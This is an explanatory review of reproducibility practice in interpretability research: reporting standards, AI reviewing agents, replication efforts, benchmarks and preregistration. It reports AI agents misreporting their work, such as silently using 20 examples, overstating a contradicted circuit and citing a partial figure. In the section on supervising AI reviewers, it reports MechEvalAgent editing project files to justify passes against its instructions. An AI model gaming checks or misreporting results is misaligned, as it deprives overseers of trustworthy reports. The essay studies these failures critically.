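Another team should be able to repeat an experiment from the report without asking the original researchers anything. Lan and colleagues recommend publishing the interventions, thresholds, datasets and code in a structured format, so an auditor can recompute the statistics. The table gives a longer list and pairs each item with a failure it would have prevented or exposed. Many of these examples come from *The Story is Not the Science*, which examined 30 interpretability projects by researchers and AI agents.

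| What to report | Failure it would have prevented or exposed |
|---|---|
| Code for every experiment | One published repository had no code for two of the paper's experiments, and another contained a notebook that would not open |
| Software versions | Missing packages and incompatible interfaces stopped code from running |
| Exact model, including any substitution | An agent's code switched to GPT-2 Medium after another model failed to load, and a reviewer mistook this for an unexplained choice |
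| All prompts, and the reason for excluding any | An agent scored a circuit on only the first 20 examples and didn't mention it |
| Random seeds, with results from several | A new random draw of texts changed the ranking of the SAE features that van der Ben and colleagues studied |
| Place, type and strength of the intervention | Huang found a program that zeroed the wrong list of numbers and still produced a ranking of heads |
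| Data behind each number | An agent reported a neuron's effect as +0.13 for a whole task, but the figure came from one part of it |
| Failed attempts and contrary results | An agent claimed that a circuit was important, although ablating it had only 0.73 times the effect of a random ablation |

Leaving out examples can make a result look more precise than it is. The agent that used only 20 examples was studying how a model completes acronyms. It scored its circuit with a correlation between logits, which was 0.66 on those examples and 0.72 in a rerun on the full dataset. If each example supplies one data point, a correlation of 0.66 from 20 examples has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.31 to 0.85. The two results are therefore compatible, but readers who thought the agent had used the full dataset would have trusted the 0.66 too much.

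The exact model matters because findings can go out of date. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, tested 50 widely cited claims about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classified 22 of the claims as expired, meaning that no more than a fifth of the original effect remained, and another 17 as weakened. For example, a 2023 study found that 55% of ChatGPT's citations were fake, but recent models rarely invent citations. Most of the 50 claims concern behaviour, not internal mechanisms, but a circuit that explains why an old model makes a mistake may not help explain a new model that doesn't make it. A product name such as "ChatGPT" isn't specific enough, because the model behind it changes.

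Readers also need to know which attempts failed in order to judge the one that succeeded. If a researcher tests many layers and reports only the one that passed a significance test, a chance result can look like a real effect.

Published code may not produce the published numbers. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, had a language model check the code and data behind 4,452 articles in five economics journals. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices (78%). Many of these may not affect an article's conclusions, but the high rate suggests that researchers should rerun everything from scratch before they publish.

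### Running the code behind 30 projects

*The Story is Not the Science* introduced MechEvalAgent, an AI system that reviews interpretability research by running the code as well as reading the report. Of the 30 projects it reviewed, AI agents had produced 20. Ten of these tried to repeat known results, such as the IOI circuit, and ten explored open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The other ten were published repositories by human researchers, including the one for ROME. MechEvalAgent answered a checklist of pass-or-fail questions on three topics:

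- Coherence: whether the conclusions match the results, and whether the code follows the plan.
- Reproducibility: whether the code runs correctly, and whether a fresh attempt gives the same results.
- Generalisability: whether the finding holds for a new model, new data or a related task.

Over 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure. However, a project could fail on reproducibility even if its main result was reproducible. It could fail for containing duplicated or irrelevant code, or because a block of code produced an error, and the AI agents often made early errors that they fixed in later blocks.

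In one of the more serious failures, the agent that tried to repeat the IOI result wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" the circuit it had found. But the circuit's logit difference was −4.2% of the full model's, so the circuit gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit than the correct one. The agent may have remembered the published conclusion and ignored its own data.

Three of the paper's authors reviewed the projects with the same checklists, one reviewer per project, and found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these and flagged 51 more. The human reviewers averaged 2.2 hours per project, while MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes for a project by an agent and about an hour for one by humans.

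The 51 extra problems probably include some false alarms. MechEvalAgent reviewed each project three times, and a failure in any run counted. If it wrongly failed a project on a given question 5% of the time, and the runs were independent, three runs would produce a false alarm about 14% of the time. Some disagreements also came from different readings of the checklist. For example, MechEvalAgent counted repeated blocks of code as redundant, but the human reviewers didn't. The reviewers rated its evaluations above 4.7 out of 5 on average, but they were judging their own system.

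Agreement with the human reviewers was above 80% for the full system. It fell to an average of about 45% for two restricted versions, one given only the final report and one that could read the code but not run it. Part of this drop was inevitable because nobody can tell from a report alone whether the code runs, but peer reviewers who don't run the code have the same problem.

AI reviewers also need supervision. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Stricter instructions nearly eliminated these edits, and the developers also restricted the agent's access to the files. MechEvalAgent also missed 20 problems that the human reviewers found, including the misreported +0.13.

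These findings don't show how often published interpretability papers fail, because AI agents produced two thirds of the projects and the ten human repositories were not a random sample of the field.

### Repeating a finding from the claim alone

MechEvalAgent worked from the original code. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems a harder task, using claims from 16 recent interpretability papers. Each system received only a claim and had to design and run its own experiment without access to the paper or its code. Three human experts scored the attempts.

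| What the experts scored | Mechanist's average score |
|---|---|
| Use of data | 87.2% |
| Experimental design | 83.3% |
| Execution | 92.2% |
| Analysis of results | 86.5% |

Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, scored about 9 to 13 points lower. AI Scientist, an earlier research agent, scored 31 to 38 points lower, mainly because it used up its attempts on problems such as missing software and unusual file layouts.

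These scores measure how soundly the systems ran their experiments, not how many of the 16 claims held up. A system could score highly even if its results contradicted a paper, as long as it ran a careful experiment and gave a plausible explanation for the difference. Even a count of successful replications would be imprecise with so few papers. If half of the 16 claims had held up, the 95% confidence interval for the field's replication rate would run from roughly 25% to 75%, assuming a random sample.

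Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a much larger effort that covered machine learning as a whole. In a 19-day event, 1,221 people used coding agents to test papers accepted at ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference. Automated judges considered at least one claim verified in 51% of the 2,226 papers, and at least one false or contested in 23%. Full reproduction was a demanding standard because the papers averaged 16 claims each, and 266 papers (12%) counted as meeting it. Independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers, so a single attempt to repeat a paper can be misleading, whether it succeeds or fails.

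### A proposal for continuous review

Both of the competing explanations in the group composition dispute had passed peer review. Lan and colleagues use this case to argue that review should continue after publication. They propose three things:

1. A public platform for comments, replications, negative results and other findings too small for a paper.
2. Guidelines that researchers develop from these discussions and can revise at any time, as on Wikipedia.
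3. Software that traces each claim back to the evidence and assumptions behind it, and alerts people who follow the claim if one of those assumptions turns out to be false.

Researchers already do some of this informally, but the results are easy to miss. For example, a commenter on a forum post about the IOI circuit tested the circuit with causal scrubbing and recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference. Someone who read only the IOI paper wouldn't know about this result. Lan and colleagues' platform would collect such results and give contributors public credit. When Lan and colleagues proposed the platform, they had not yet recruited users or tested the idea.

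Lan and colleagues also address the worry that standards would restrict exploration. They reply that guidelines should cover only minimum requirements, and that the community should remove any that prove arbitrary. Others might object that the field is too young or changes too quickly for standards. Lan and colleagues answer that early drafts would reveal where researchers disagree, and that general approaches such as activation patching and steering are likely to last. They accept that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, so they want guidelines to be only one part of judging a study.

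The reply about exploration is convincing for reporting standards, since stating a random seed doesn't limit what anyone can study. Rules about methods are riskier, as one of Lan and colleagues' examples shows. They imagine auditors checking a study of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The auditors reproduce the study's main plots, but notice that it measured success only by the probability of the label "urgent". When they switch to logit difference, several components that had looked important have little effect or a negative one, so they reject the study's central claim. But logit difference can mislead too, and a hospital may have good reason to care about the probability of "urgent". The auditors would need to investigate why the two measures disagree, because the disagreement alone isn't enough to reject the claim.

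The reply about false assurance is weaker, because parts of the proposal could encourage such assurance. Lan and colleagues want outsiders to be able to certify findings, and they sketch software that would grade circuits from A to E on minimality. They say people should make the final judgement, but a busy reader might look only at the grade.

### New places to publish replications

Replications have been hard to publish, and the BlackboxNLP workshop tried to change that. Its *Call for Papers* (2026) announced a special track for papers of up to six pages that reproduce established interpretability results and add, for example, better statistics or tests on new models. The workshop's reproducibility challenge also invited researchers to find out which parts of a method produce its reported gains. It explicitly welcomed negative results as evidence about the limits of a claim.

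NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track for its December 2026 meeting. In its early years the challenge ran mostly as workshops alongside conferences, and it held its first in-person conference in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026). NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) requires a study to pass review at the journal TMLR first. Successful and failed replications are equally welcome, but the original paper must have appeared in 2025 or later. This excludes the IOI circuit and many of the other findings that interpretability researchers still build on.

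Second Look Research, a group that replicates AI safety and interpretability studies and publishes the code, ran a fellowship in summer 2026. Its early results mostly concern models' behavior rather than their internal workings. For example, it found that the results of Google's experiments on monitoring a model's written reasoning still hold for newer models such as GPT-5.5. The fellows also found incomplete code and settings that differed from those in the papers.

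Volunteer replications can correct individual findings, but they can't show how reliable the field is overall, because volunteers choose which papers to replicate. They may prefer papers they already doubt, or ones with code that is easy to run.

### Comparing methods on a shared benchmark

If two teams test their methods on different tasks, readers can't tell which method is better. Aaron Mueller and others released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025 to allow fair comparisons. It provides the same tasks, prompts and measures for every method, and some of its test data is private so that researchers can't tune their methods to it.

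MIB has two parts. The first compares methods for finding circuits, and scores each method on circuits of several sizes. One score rewards high faithfulness, and the other rewards faithfulness close to 1. A simplified example shows why it needs both:

| | Small circuit | Medium circuit | Large circuit | Average faithfulness | Average distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
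| Method B | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.13 | 0.27 |

Method B is better at finding components that help with the task, perhaps because it leaves out those that work against the right answer. Method A's circuits behave more like the full model.

The second part compares methods for finding where a model represents a particular variable, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. It scores them by whether swapping the variable between prompts changes the output as predicted.

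Mueller and the other developers found that the best methods for finding circuits were those that estimate each connection's effect from gradients, such as EAP-IG, and those that train a mask to select connections. Distributed alignment search (DAS) was best at finding variables. SAE features did no better than the model's own neurons.

A high rank on MIB doesn't show that an explanation is correct. The scores don't measure how much EAP-IG's circuits vary with the sample of prompts, or whether a DAS direction works through a route the model doesn't normally use. Lan and colleagues recommend also testing methods on InterpBench, where the right circuits are known.

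### Preregistration and what is still missing

Interpretability researchers now have a shared benchmark, well-understood controls and places to publish replications, but using them is mostly voluntary. Lan and colleagues note that the field has no widely accepted and consistently enforced way to check experiments. Its practices for doing so are still far from those of clinical medicine, where researchers routinely register trials before they begin.

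Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis, measure and analysis before running the experiment, so that readers can verify which choices came before the data. Lan and colleagues recommend it, and some researchers already follow parts of it without publishing a plan. Kadu and colleagues fixed their criteria in advance, Huang committed to reporting a rerun whatever the result, and Jacopin labelled a later recount as exploratory.

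*The Story is Not the Science* reports that the code did not match the plan in 23.3% of cases, which gives some idea of what preregistration could catch. Comparing code with a plan can reveal when a researcher has quietly replaced the intended method with one that gives better results. For the human repositories, however, the plan came from the finished paper, so the comparison could not detect changes the researchers made before publication.

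Preregistration is also easier to cheat on in interpretability than in medicine. A clinical trial can take years, but an experiment like Huang's takes minutes, so a dishonest researcher could run it first and register it afterwards. Private test data, as in MIB, make this harder. Researchers could also promise to generate their final test prompts from a random number that nobody knows yet, such as the result of next week's lottery. This would prevent them from choosing final prompts to suit their hypothesis, while still letting them explore with other prompts.

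The field also needs an estimate of how many of its published findings hold up. Psychologists tried to estimate this for their field in 2015 by repeating 100 published studies. Interpretability researchers could draw 100 published claims at random, agree on what would count as success for each, and assign each claim to two independent teams. They could then estimate, to within about 10 percentage points, the share of claims that hold up. Disagreements between teams would show how far to trust a single replication.
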